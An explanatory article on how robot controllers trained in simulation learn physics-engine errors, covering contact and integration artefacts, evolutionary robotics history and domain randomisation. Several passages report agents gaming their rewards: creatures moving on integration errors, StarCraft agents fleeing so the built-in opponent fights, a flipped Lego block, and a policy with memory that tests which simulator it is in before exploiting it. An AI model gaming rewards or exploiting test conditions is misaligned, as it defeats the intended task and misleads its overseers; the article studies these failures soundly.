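# Agents that learn the physics engine rather than the world: causes and tests

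## What a physics engine computes and how an agent can learn its errors

A physics engine is a program that computes how simulated bodies move, touch and respond to forces, one small time step at a time. Robotics researchers train controllers in these programs because a simulated robot can fall a million times without damage. All of the controller's training data then comes from the engine, which only approximates the floors, gears and objects the controller is meant to work with, and which also has errors of its own. The controller may therefore have learned how one particular program behaves rather than how physical bodies behave.

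The usual training method is reinforcement learning. An agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, is in most cases a neural network, and training adjusts the network to increase the total reward over time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, gives the example of a cleaning robot that gains reward as it brings a mug closer to the sink and loses reward if the mug breaks. The robot learns to handle the mug by trial and error, without being told how mugs behave.

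Training an agent in simulation takes many trials, which *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) puts at days or years of simulated time and billions of calls to the simulator. Speed is therefore very valuable. The review *Physical AI* (2026) cites speed-ups of 100 to 1,000 times from running physics and training on the same graphics processor, enough to train walking policies for four-legged robots in minutes.

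The engine is one part of a simulator, which also contains the scene, a description of the robot, simulated sensors and the code that computes the reward. The simplest setup trains a policy on one fixed task. In open-ended training, the agent faces a large, growing or self-generated range of tasks. Dharna and colleagues describe one such method, PAIRED, in which a second learning program keeps producing levels that are hard for the agent but easy for a rival agent. The engine normally stays the same across all these levels.

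The reality gap is the performance a policy loses when it moves from the simulator to the real system. Part of this gap comes from artefacts, which are behaviours that occur in the simulator because of its approximations or bugs and do not occur in the real system.

### One step of the engine

*A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical simulator's work into three routines: computing the dynamics of bodies without contact, detecting collisions, and computing contact forces. A time-stepping rule connects these routines. Common robot benchmarks use steps of 2 or 4 milliseconds, so the cycle runs 500 or 250 times per simulated second.

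The engine starts with forces. The governing equation is

M·a + b = u + Jᵀ·f

where M holds the masses and inertias, a the accelerations, b gravity and the effects of rotation, u the motor torques and f the contact forces; J converts motions of the joints into motions of the contact points. At first the engine leaves f out and solves for the acceleration that the robot would have if it touched nothing. This part rests on textbook mechanics and fast, well-established algorithms. Its weak point is what people feed into it. A wrong mass gives a wrong acceleration, and the engine will apply any force that the designer of a scene allows, possible or not. The "box surfing" of OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents in 2019 depended on a force of that kind, with which an agent could push itself along without touching the ground.

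The engine then performs integration, which uses the accelerations to compute new velocities and positions. It holds each acceleration fixed for a whole time step, although real acceleration changes continuously, so every step introduces a small error. If these errors accumulate in one direction, the simulated system gains or loses energy with no physical cause, which engineers call energy drift.

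The engine then detects contacts by computing, for each nearby pair of shapes, a signed distance (negative if they overlap), the points where they meet and the direction in which to push them apart. It does this only at discrete moments. A ball moving at 10 metres per second covers 4 centimetres in a 4-millisecond step, so it can pass through a 2-centimetre wall between one check and the next. Some engines also test the path between checks, which takes more computation. Slower bodies end up partly inside each other, and Le Lidec and colleagues explain that engines of this stepping type cannot avoid such overlaps without corrections that require too much computation for robotics. The common remedy, the Baumgarte correction, adds a separating velocity that grows with the depth of the overlap. This stops the overlap from growing, but it also means that the overlap itself pushes the bodies apart.

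The push can be violent even when the shapes don't actually overlap. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, recorded every physics step of robot benchmarks to find violent pushes. In one episode, a policy placed a can in a basket and let go. Within a single step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, a gain of 2.4 joules, while no part of the robot touched it. The engine, PhysX, had computed that the can was inside the basket's wall. Across 99 such events on this task, the median computed overlap was 21.5 millimetres, but in the 35 episodes that the researchers traced, the shapes were a median of 15 millimetres apart. A fixed threshold in the distance calculation caused the error by misclassifying small triangles in thin walls. PhysX then removed the whole false overlap in one 4-millisecond step, which for 21.5 millimetres requires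 a speed of 5.4 metres per second.

Last, the engine solves for the contact forces, which must satisfy physical laws. Bodies can push each other but not pull, and only while they touch (the Signorini condition). Friction cannot exceed a fixed multiple μ of the force pressing the surfaces together (Coulomb's law). Friction on a sliding body acts directly against the direction of sliding (the maximum dissipation principle). Beker and colleagues note that nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows manageably with problem size) for solving these conditions at many contacts at once. Most modern engines therefore solve an easier problem with slightly different physics.

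One widely used simplification makes a body that slides at speed s also rise from the surface at speed μ·s. With μ = 0.5, a box that slides at 1 metre per second rises at 0.5 metres per second. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) expresses the same error as a distance, with the contact force acting across a gap of h·μ·s, where h is the time step. For this box and a 2-millisecond step, the gap is 1 millimetre, so the floor holds up a box that is not resting on it. Other simplifications make objects that should stay put creep slowly sideways. The survey also notes that Bullet, ODE, PhysX and DART replace the circular limit on friction with a pyramid, which biases friction toward the pyramid's corners and makes it depend on the direction in which a body slides.

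The artefacts depend on the engine and its settings. Zhou and colleagues put the same can in the same basket at 300 resting positions, with no robot present. PhysX, with the benchmark's settings, threw the can in 91 per cent of the positions. MuJoCo, which treats contacts as slightly soft and removes an overlap over several steps, threw it in 5 per cent. PhysX with the separating speed capped at 0.1 metres per second never threw it.

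### A spring that gains energy

Energy drift is the easiest artefact to work out by hand. Take a mass of 1 kilogram on a frictionless spring. Its displacement is x, its velocity v, and its acceleration −w²x, where w is the angular frequency in radians per second. The energy is

E = ½(v² + w²x²)

and on a real frictionless spring it never changes. The most obvious way to step the motion forward is explicit Euler, which computes both updates from the old values:

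new x = x + h·v

new v = v − h·w²·x

Putting these into the formula for energy gives

new E = ½[(v − h·w²·x)² + w²(x + h·v)²]

When one multiplies out the brackets, the two terms that contain x·v have opposite signs and cancel. What remains is

new E = (1 + (wh)²)·E

The factor does not depend on x or v, so the spring gains the same proportion of energy in every step. For w = 10 and h = 0.01 the factor is 1.01. One simulated second takes a hundred steps, which multiply the energy by 1.01 to the power of 100, or about 2.7. After ten seconds the energy has grown roughly 21,000-fold. A smaller step slows the growth but does not stop it. At h = 0.001 the spring still gains about 10 per cent of its energy per second.

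The semi-implicit method, also called symplectic Euler, changes one detail. It updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position:

new v = v − h·w²·x

new x = x + h·(new v)

Under these rules the energy is not exactly constant, but substituting the updates shows that a closely related quantity, v² + w²x² − h·w²·x·v, is. The size of the last term is at most wh times the energy, so the energy stays bounded as long as wh is below 2. Above that, it grows without limit here too. With w = 10 and h = 0.01, a spring released from rest stays within about 5 per cent of its starting energy however long the simulation runs. Beker and colleagues report that most simulation frameworks use this semi-implicit scheme, so the explicit version is a teaching example and does not describe the typical modern engine. The bound holds for a smooth spring, but Le Lidec and colleagues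 point out that the jumps in velocity at contacts degrade the accuracy of any such stepping method.

For example, a 1-kilogram hopping robot might have a springy leg with w = 10, in an engine that uses explicit Euler with h = 0.01, and be rewarded for forward speed. Its motor could put 1 joule into the leg. If the robot converts that joule into forward motion at once, it moves at 1.4 metres per second. If it first lets the leg vibrate for three seconds, the engine's numerical error increases the energy to almost 20 joules, and the same release gives 6.3 metres per second. The policy can learn to delay the push through trial and error. Early in training its actions are partly random, so in some episodes the leg happens to vibrate for longer before the push. Those episodes score higher, and the learning algorithm makes the vibration more likely.

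If damping in the leg adds a deceleration of c·v, the engine still produces a net energy gain until c reaches w²h, which is 1 per second here. A real leg with that much damping would lose about 95 per cent of its stored energy during three seconds of waiting, and the robot would quiver on the spot and then barely move. Under the semi-implicit method, waiting adds almost no energy, so training would favour better use of the motor.

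### Shortcuts, and three ways to go wrong

The quivering hopper is an example of what machine-learning researchers call a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as those of the real world. Their toy example is a network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network reaches high accuracy, even on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers move the shapes around, it does no better than guessing, because it has learned their positions. Shape, position and even the number of white pixels all fit the training pictures, so the network could not have worked out from those pictures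 which rule was intended. For an agent, a shortcut is a strategy that succeeds in training by relying on a feature that does not hold outside it. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the reality gap itself can be understood as narrow adaptation to details of the simulation.

Stories about agents that cheat in simulators tend to mix up failures with different causes. One cause is a badly chosen reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. This failure doesn't depend on an error in the simulated physics, since a real arm could do the same and would get the same reward.

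Sometimes the simulator is wrong. Krakovna and colleagues also describe a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but instead exploited a simulator bug to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. The hopper is another example. Its designer did want forward speed, and rewording the reward would not fix an engine that creates energy.

Sometimes both are right and the policy relies on an incidental feature of the training scenes. Geirhos and colleagues cite image classifiers that recognise cows by the grass under them and miss a cow on a beach. Similarly, a warehouse robot trained only with heavy red boxes and light blue ones could use too much force to lift a light red box. Real boxes could match the training set, but their colour doesn't always correspond to their weight.

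A thought experiment separates these cases. If a perfect engine replaced the current one and the reward and scenes stayed the same, the sliding robot and the hopper would fail, but the Lego flip would still earn its reward and the red-box habit would still work. If the scenes were then varied, the red-box habit would fail too. The Lego flip is not a shortcut by the definition above, since it works equally well outside training, but Geirhos and colleagues also use the word for loopholes in rewards.

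Real cases can be harder to classify. Dharna and colleagues recount early experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II in which agents learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in opponent program then took over their units and fought competently, which raised the reward. The researchers fixed this by changing the boundary, so the case counts as a flaw in the environment. Dharna and colleagues remark that it would count as a flaw in the reward if the researchers had penalized the agents for leaving instead. Krakovna and colleagues treat the training environment as part of the task specification. In their view, the underlying problem with a simulator bug is a "failure of abstraction", a false assumption about how the world works that an agent can exploit. This is a reasonable way to think about who made the mistake, but it is less useful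 for finding out what a policy has learned, because a wrong reward, a wrong engine and a coincidence in the scenes require different tests.

### Why training reward cannot tell a law from an artefact

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to raise its average total reward over episodes run in the simulator. The engine's update rule produces every state in those episodes, so changing the real world without changing the engine would not affect the trained policy. The learning algorithm also receives no label separating the line of the update rule that implements Newton's second law from the line that sets a rounding threshold. Both lines help determine the next state, and training adjusts the policy to their combined effect. Dharna and colleagues likewise conclude from the StarCraft agents that the learning algorithm does not differentiate between engaging with a simulation and exploiting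 its artefacts.

A simulation artefact can affect a policy's score. Zhou and colleagues tested one policy, LingBot-VA, on five tasks that involve placing or stacking objects in thin-walled containers. An ejection or similar false contact response occurred in 40 of its failures and 19 of its successes, since a can that flies out sometimes lands back in the basket. When they replayed the recorded actions with the separating speed capped around the event, 21 of the 40 failures became successes and 10 of the 19 successes became failures. Some of these reversals may have occurred because the recorded actions no longer fitted the new motion. The policy was already trained and could not learn from these tests, but a training run with the same success check would have rewarded whatever the policy did before the ejection in those 10 successes.

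Testing an agent on held-out tasks does not expose its reliance on the engine's errors if those tasks run in the same engine, so the hopper would pass. A wider range of tasks does help against coincidences. For example, a generator that varies the colours of boxes soon makes colour useless as a guide to weight. But variety does not remove the spring error. If all the tasks run on explicit Euler, vibrating springs gain energy in all of them, and within training that regularity appears as dependable as gravity. The error only becomes apparent through a check that does not share it, such as a second engine, a real robot, or an audit of where the energy came from.

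Whether a policy finds an artefact depends on the engine's settings and the strength of the learning algorithm. *Physical AI* lists overlapping bodies, spurious impulses and contacts that stick when they should slip as artefacts that reinforcement learning can exploit, and adds that the time step, collision shapes, solver tolerances and contact softness determine which of them a policy can reach. Krakovna and colleagues expect a very good algorithm to find intricate solutions to a slightly misspecified task where a poorer one would find something closer to the intended behaviour. A newer training method may therefore exploit artefacts in an engine that caused no problems with an older one.

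### Learning the engine as a matter of degree

Policies trained in simulation do learn about the world, because an engine and the world agree closely on most motions. *CLASH* (2026), a paper on correcting simulated collisions with real data, lists misdirected friction and overlapping bodies among the errors caused by the usual simplifications, but still rates modern simulators as a generally useful approximation of how bodies move after an impact. Zhou and colleagues compared eight policies on RoboDojo, a benchmark with matching results from real robots, and found a rank correlation of 0.81 between success in simulation and success in reality. That is well short of perfect, but much higher than one would expect if the policies had learned only the engine's quirks. However, Le Lidec and colleagues warn that some common approximations can severely widen the reality gap. An older comparison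 quoted in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* found that engines pushed past their stable time step "effectively simulate a different physics model", in which a robot hand could no longer hold its object.

The same engine error can be harmless to one policy and decisive for another, as the spring shows. Under explicit Euler, a hopper that touches down for a twentieth of a second gains about 5 per cent in energy, a smaller error than many made in measuring a real leg's mass or stiffness. If the hopper vibrates for three seconds, its energy grows almost twentyfold. Even the well-behaved semi-implicit method makes the spring swing about 0.04 per cent too fast. This error never affects a policy that watches the mass and reacts to it, but one that acts on memorised timings would be half a swing out of step after about twelve and a half minutes.

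The main question is how much of a policy's success depends on differences between the engine and the world. One can measure this by removing a single artefact and changing nothing else. Whether the network also contains an internal model of the engine is a separate question, and the hopper does not need one. Zhou and colleagues came close to this measurement when they repaired the faulty threshold in PhysX and ran LingBot-VA again. After the repair, it succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes on the five container tasks, up from 89. On 39 other tasks, it succeeded in 719 of 780 episodes, compared with 721 before.

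## 1994 to 2015: evolved controllers that failed outside the simulator

Researchers who bred virtual creatures and robot controllers by artificial evolution ran into simulator errors long before reinforcement learning became the usual training method. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random designs, runs each one in a simulator and gives it a score, called its fitness. It makes new designs by copying the better ones with random changes and mixing parts of two parent designs, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of generations. Fitness, like reward in reinforcement learning, does not distinguish good walking from movement caused by a numerical error.

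### Creatures that moved on numerical errors

The best-known early case is Karl Sims's *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994). Sims built creatures from jointed blocks controlled by small neural networks, and evolved the bodies and networks together for tasks such as swimming and walking. Some creatures evolved to move by twitching small body parts very fast. The physics engine's integration errors accumulated over the twitches and moved the creatures at unrealistic speeds.

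Fast twitches help a controller because they increase the error. In the spring example from the previous section, a vibration ten times as fast gains a hundred times as much energy per step. Other stepping methods have different errors, but they are also least accurate for motions that are fast compared with the time step.

Researchers mostly shared such stories informally, as Dharna and colleagues note, until Joel Lehman and colleagues collected them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020). In another case from the collection, coarse time steps let creatures sink into the floor, and they gained free energy when the engine pushed them out. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, describe a similar effect as common in simulations, where robots jump unrealistically high when they hit the ground. Some odd behavior came from a fault in the reward rather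 than in the physics. When Sims rewarded speed over the ground, some creatures grew tall and fell over, as a real tower would.

Sims's creatures existed only in simulation, so their tricks did no harm. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had warned in 1992 of "a near certainty" that programs that worked on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones, partly because real sensors give at best a fuzzy approximation of what they measure.

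### Too little noise and too much

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether adding noise to a simulator would solve this problem. They used the Khepera, a cylindrical robot 5.8 centimetres wide with two motorised wheels and eight infrared sensors that respond to nearby objects and can also measure light. They wrote a simulator for this one robot and fitted its equations to measurements of the real sensors and wheels.

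The researchers evolved small neural networks for two tasks. In a 50-centimetre square arena with four cardboard cylinders, the robot had to cover ground quickly, in lines as straight as possible, without hitting anything. In a larger arena, it had to drive toward a desk lamp from a random starting direction. They ran each task five times at each of three noise levels on the simulated sensors and motors: none, the amount they had measured on the real robot, and double that amount. They then loaded the evolved networks onto the real robot and scored, out of ten, how good the behaviour was in simulation and how closely the real behaviour matched it.

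| Noise in the simulator | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match | Light: quality | Light: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Measured noise gave the closest match in both tasks. This is weak evidence, since each average covers only five runs and the researchers scored the match by eye. In the light-seeking task, scores ranged from 4 to 8 without noise and from 6 to 10 with measured noise. The individual failures are more informative, because Jakobi and colleagues worked out how they happened.

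One network that evolved without noise steered the simulated robot around the room indefinitely by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The network did not respond to obstacles on one side, but this did not matter as long as every turn was exact. The real robot could not turn that precisely, so it failed to settle into the circuit and eventually hit objects.

A network that evolved with double noise was close to optimal at finding the lamp in simulation but useless on the real robot. It used two light sensors, each controlling the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors received so little light that their readings fell into the lowest band of the network's input, and the robot did not move forward. In the simulator, the extra noise occasionally pushed both readings out of that band at the same time, which drove the robot forward. The real sensors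 were not noisy enough to do this. The real robot jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

The result complicates the idea that noise hides a simulator's flaws. In the second failure, the controller could not work without the noise, which was itself an artefact of the simulator. Jakobi and colleagues considered their support for the idea inconclusive. They also pointed out that the Khepera is probably much easier to simulate accurately than many other robots.

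### Jakobi's minimal simulations

Maja Matarić and Dave Cliff doubted in 1996 that the method would scale, arguing that more complicated robots would need more complicated simulators, which would eventually be too slow or too difficult to build. The alternative, evolving controllers on real hardware, was already slow. One group had needed 65 hours to evolve a Khepera controller that avoided collisions. Jakobi (1997) answered in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* that a simulator does not have to be accurate or complete if evolution cannot exploit its errors.

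His method starts with a list of the interactions between the robot and its surroundings that are enough for the intended behaviour. He calls this list the base set, and the simulator must model it at least roughly. Everything else in the simulator is an "implementation aspect", a detail that the programmer had to fill in but that has no basis in reality. For example, a camera pixel that points at a dark wall might return anything from 0 to 13, depending on the lighting. If the simulator always returns 7, a controller could come to depend on that value.

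Jakobi varies the implementation aspects so widely from trial to trial that a controller can score well consistently only by ignoring them. He varies the base set only by about as much as the programmer thinks the model may be wrong, so that controllers learn to tolerate the model's inaccuracy. The variation has to take place between trials. The double noise of 1995 varied from moment to moment, but it was present in every trial, so a controller could rely on it. Jakobi therefore also varies the noise level between trials.

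He tried this first on a memory task for the Khepera. The robot drives down a corridor, passes a light on its left or right, and must turn toward that side at a T-junction. The simulator contained no T-junction. After a certain distance, the program rotated the robot by 90 degrees and moved it to the middle of another endless corridor. The wall ahead and the open space on both sides were then roughly right, but the robot had a solid wall behind it where the real maze has an opening. For that stretch of wall, the program made the sensors return high values in some trials, low values in others and random values in the rest. It also varied the width of the corridors between 13 and 23 centimetres.

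The whole simulator took about 300 lines of code. A run of about 1,000 generations took four hours, compared with more than 17 months for the same number of trials on a real robot. Jakobi loaded a typical evolved network onto the Khepera, and the robot turned the correct way in all 60 trials. Twenty of these were in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in training.

In the second task, a camera-guided robot on an overhead frame, or gantry, had to approach a white triangle and not a white square while lamps flashed at different frequencies. Researchers had previously evolved controllers for this task on the real machine in about 36 hours. These were roughly 80 per cent reliable in steady light and failed completely under the flashing lamps. Jakobi's simulator specified little about vision except that pixels on the dark walls return 0 to 13 and pixels on the white shapes return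 14 or 15. How it generated values within these ranges changed from trial to trial, and pixels that pointed at the floor or ceiling could return anything. Under the flashing lamps, the controller evolved in this simulator reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials when it was on the right and 97 of 100 when it was on the left.

Jakobi also changed the type of neural network, so the comparison with the earlier controllers does not isolate the effect of randomising the simulator. With the original type, repeated runs in the randomised simulator produced no reliable controller. He acknowledges the drawback that the more a simulator varies, the harder it is to evolve a controller that works in all its versions.

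### Errors that survive the variation

Jakobi's argument holds only if the versions of an implementation aspect have nothing in common, which he concedes is hard to ensure. For the hopping robot from the previous section, varying the leg's stiffness or the time step would not be enough, because an undamped leg gains energy under explicit Euler in every version. The programmer would have to vary the stepping method, which requires knowing that the method is a problem.

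Even this might not work, because Jakobi's fitness is an average over trials. Suppose half the trials ran on a perfect engine, in which waiting gained the hopper nothing. It would travel at 1.4 metres per second in those trials and 6.3 in the others, so waiting would still average about 3.9. When fitness is an average, random variation eliminates a shortcut only if the shortcut loses more in the trials where it fails than it gains where it works. This was true for the Khepera, because a robot that relied on a false reading at the junction would turn the wrong way and lose a large bonus. Scoring each controller by its worst trial would remove the hopper's advantage from waiting as well.

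Mouret and colleagues make the more practical objection that Jakobi gave no general procedure for deciding what to vary and by how much. A user therefore has to experiment and fine-tune the simulator, and for walking robots it is hard to know where to add the noise. Jakobi reported that controllers evolved in a minimal simulation let an eight-legged robot walk and avoid obstacles. This shows that an expert could work out what to vary for a walking robot, but it does not provide a method for doing so.

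### Predicting where the simulator is wrong

Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux developed the transferability approach, which leaves the simulator unchanged and keeps evolution away from behaviours that the simulator reproduces badly. Mouret and colleagues demonstrate it on a four-legged robot with eight motors. All the motors follow sine waves that depend on two numbers, which set the robot's posture and the size of its leg movements. Fitness is the distance the robot covers in ten seconds.

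When the researchers evolved gaits only in simulation, the best ones covered an average of 1,294 millimetres there and 411 on the real robot. The real distances had a standard deviation of 425 millimetres, so some gaits transferred far better than others. To find out why, the researchers ran 5,500 trials in the simulator, spread over the possible pairs of numbers, and another 5,500 on the real robot. The simulator had four regions of fast gaits, while the real robot had only one important region. The two sets of results agreed in a small area, but many gaits there covered more than 900 millimetres both in simulation and on the robot. Mouret and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the simulator's inaccurate modelling of foot slip and to unstable gaits, in which small errors grow.

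Nobody would normally run thousands of real trials, so the method estimates the disagreement from a few. For each controller i that has run on the real robot, D_i is the difference between its simulated and real paths. For an untested controller x, the predicted disagreement is a weighted average:

D(x) = (w₁·D₁ + … + wₙ·Dₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

The weight w_i is larger the more closely x behaves like controller i in simulation. The comparison uses the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and its final heading. The evolutionary algorithm then optimises two objectives, high simulated fitness and low D(x). Every 20 generations, the controller that differs most from the rest of the population runs on the real robot, and the result improves the estimate. At the end, the researchers choose the fastest gait whose predicted disagreement is acceptably small.

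With about ten real trials per run, this method produced gaits that performed almost the same in simulation and reality. They went farther on the real robot than gaits from any of the alternatives, which included evolution directly on the robot with 20 trials, and simulation followed by ten steps of fine-tuning on the robot. They did not reach the best possible distance, which was about 1,500 millimetres in both simulation and reality. The method misses some gaits that work well on the real robot, because the simulator models them inaccurately.

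Mouret and colleagues argue that predicting where the simulator will disagree with reality is easier than correcting the simulator. Correcting the impossible jumps would require a better model of contact, while a limit on the height of the robot's centre is enough to reject them. But this works only if the chosen measurements distinguish badly simulated gaits from accurately simulated ones. If a gait exploited a friction error but had a similar distance, height and heading to an accurately simulated gait, the formula would rate it as safe until someone tested it. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) extended the approach from a single gait to a collection of walking gaits evolved in one run.

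### From ten neurons to large networks

These experiments showed that even very small controllers can depend on a simulator's errors. Jakobi's Khepera networks in the T-maze had ten neurons, and the quadruped's gait had two adjustable numbers. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) still cites the 1995 Khepera study as evidence that an agent can find behaviour that performs well in simulation and poorly in reality, a failure now known as model exploitation. The experiments also showed that a crude simulator can produce a controller that works reliably in reality, if someone knows which of the simulator's features to trust.

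That knowledge is harder to obtain for larger networks and more complicated bodies. Jakobi could list by hand what a small robot senses in a corridor, but a robot hand that handles objects has many contacts, and simulating each one depends on approximations of the kind described in the previous section. Mapping every combination of settings, as was done for the quadruped, is also impractical. At the same density, a third adjustable number would raise the 5,500 real trials to about 400,000, or about 47 days of continuous walking, and neural networks can have millions of such numbers. Domain randomisation, a descendant of Jakobi's method, applies random variation to much larger networks, but its users still have to decide what to vary.

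## From 2016: training across randomised simulators

Domain randomisation trains one policy in many versions of a simulator. At the start of each episode, the program draws a set of parameters μ, such as masses, friction coefficients and delays, from a distribution ρ that the researchers have chosen. Training then searches for the policy π with the highest average reward across the draws:

J(π) = E[R(π, μ)], with μ drawn from ρ

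R(π, μ) is the average total reward that the policy π earns in the version with parameters μ, and E is the average over all versions. If μ never changes, this is ordinary reinforcement learning. Some of the first large networks trained across randomised simulators worked from camera images.

### Random textures

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to find an object on a table from a single camera image. They built on a 2016 experiment in which Fereshteh Sadeghi and Sergey Levine trained a drone controller on rendered scenes and then flew a real drone through hallways. Avoiding walls takes little precision, but to grasp an object, a robot must know the object's position to within a centimetre or two.

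Every training image showed a new scene. The program added up to ten irrelevant objects and randomised the positions of everything on the table, the lights, and the position and angle of the camera. It covered every surface, including the robot, with random flat colours, gradients or checker patterns. Nothing in these scenes looked realistic, but Tobin and colleagues hoped that with enough variety in training, the network would handle real images as one more variation.

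On 480 real photographs of eight geometric shapes, the network's error averaged about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 on simulated images. A robot that used the network's estimates picked up the right object from a cluttered table in 38 of 40 attempts. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell sharply if the images used fewer than 1,000 different textures. When the researchers left the irrelevant objects out of training, the error on cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres.

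This works because colour gives no information about position once every object can have any colour. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) states the condition formally. An image depends on relevant properties x, such as an object's position, and irrelevant properties e, such as its texture. If the correct answer does not depend on e, training on the average error over many values of e pushes the network toward predictions that also do not depend on e.

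Mass and friction don't meet this condition. A robot has to push a heavy object harder than a light one, so the best action depends on the parameter that the program varies. A policy can either use one action that works tolerably for all masses or estimate the object's mass.

### Random masses, friction and delays

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, compared these two options. They trained a robot arm in MuJoCo to push a puck to a target on a table, and varied 95 parameters. The mass of each arm segment ranged from 0.25 to 4 times its default value, the damping of each joint from 0.2 to 20 times its default, and the puck's friction coefficient from 0.1 to 5. These values stayed fixed during each episode, while sensor noise and the delay between actions changed at every step.

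One policy had a memory, a network layer that carries information from each step to the next. It never received the parameters, but it could infer something about them from how the arm and puck had responded so far. On the real arm it succeeded in 89 per cent of 28 trials, almost the same as its 91 per cent in simulation. A policy without memory succeeded in 67 per cent of 12 trials. A policy with neither memory nor randomised training succeeded in 51 per cent of trials in the randomised simulator and failed all 10 trials on the real arm.

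The researchers had calibrated the simulator only roughly, and the same commands moved the simulated and real arms along noticeably different paths. The memory policy worked despite this mismatch, and also when the researchers attached a bag of crisps to the bottom of the puck.

Peng and colleagues then removed one source of variation at a time. Success on the real arm fell to 29 per cent with a fixed delay, 25 per cent without sensor noise, 48 per cent with fixed puck friction and 64 per cent with fixed arm masses. Each figure comes from only 12 to 27 trials, so their order is uncertain, but the drops for delay and noise are too large to be due to chance. Noise had made almost no difference to Tobin and colleagues' network, which suggests that what to randomise depends on the task.

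### OpenAI's robot hand

In 2018, OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand in simulation to turn a block to a requested orientation. The researchers chose the ranges of the random parameters by hand and repeatedly adjusted them after tests on the robot. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) replaced this tuning with automatic domain randomisation.

Their method starts with a single simulator, set to values measured on the real robot, so each parameter's range has zero width. The program then picks one parameter, such as friction, and one end of its range. It runs episodes with friction fixed at that end while the other parameters vary within their current ranges. If the policy's average performance is above an upper threshold, the program moves that end outward by a fixed step, and if it is below a lower threshold, the program moves the end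 back inward. The ranges therefore widen only as fast as the policy learns to handle them. When the researchers used wide ranges from the start, training took longer.

The randomisation covered gravity, friction and object shapes, along with effects that MuJoCo does not model, such as play in the motors' gears. The researchers also added disturbances from randomly generated neural networks to stand in for physical effects that nobody had modelled.

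Each method's score on the block task was the number of orientations the hand reached in a row, up to a maximum of 50. Simulation scores are averages over 500 trials, and real-hand scores are averages over 10.

| Ranges used in training | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

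With equal training, the policy with hand-set ranges did slightly better in simulation than the one with automatically set ranges, but about five times worse in reality. The simulated test used the same hand-set ranges, so the first policy was tested under its training conditions. A randomised simulator is a more informative test if its range of conditions differs from the one in training, though the result still applies only to the conditions someone thought to include.

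The camera system is an even clearer example, because the network that estimated the cube's orientation more accurately in simulation was useless outside it. Training on randomised images raised the error from 4 to 6.5 degrees in simulation but reduced it from 129 to 7.8 degrees on real images.

After roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, the hand could solve a Rubik's cube. An ordinary program worked out the sequence of moves, and the policy controlled the fingers. Besides randomising the simulator, Akkaya and colleagues added tendons and pulleys to the simulated fingers and fitted them to recordings of the real hand, which also improved performance significantly.

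"Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand" suggests that training across wide ranges of simulator settings works because a network of limited size cannot memorise a separate solution for every simulator. A policy with memory would have to learn a general way of adjusting to whichever simulator it is in, and could use the same method on the real robot. The paper reports clear signs of such adjustment.

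### When a policy identifies the simulator

In Jakobi's explanation, controllers succeed by ignoring whatever varies. Peng and colleagues instead describe their memory policy as performing implicit system identification, meaning that it estimates the system's properties while it acts. This helps when mass varies between the randomised simulators, but it could also preserve an exploit that randomisation would otherwise eliminate.

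Suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 for walking normally in every draw of the simulator, while an exploit earns 30 in a share p of the draws and 0 in the others. A policy that cannot tell the draws apart must use the same behaviour in all of them. The exploit earns 30p on average, so training favours it only if p is above 1/3.

A policy with memory can test whether the exploit works and walk if it doesn't. If the test costs 1, this policy earns on average

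30p + 10(1 − p) − 1 = 9 + 20p

which is more than 10 whenever p is above 0.05. At p = 0.1, always using the exploit earns 3, always walking earns 10, and testing first earns 11. Randomisation that makes the exploit work in one draw in ten would stop the first kind of policy from using it, but would still train the second kind to look for it.

In general, if walking earns H, the exploit earns V and the test lowers the reward by c, the two thresholds are H/V and c/(V − H). When c is zero, an exploit is worth keeping even if it works in only a few draws. The loss from testing may often be close to zero, since a robot's ordinary movements already reveal something about its mass and friction.

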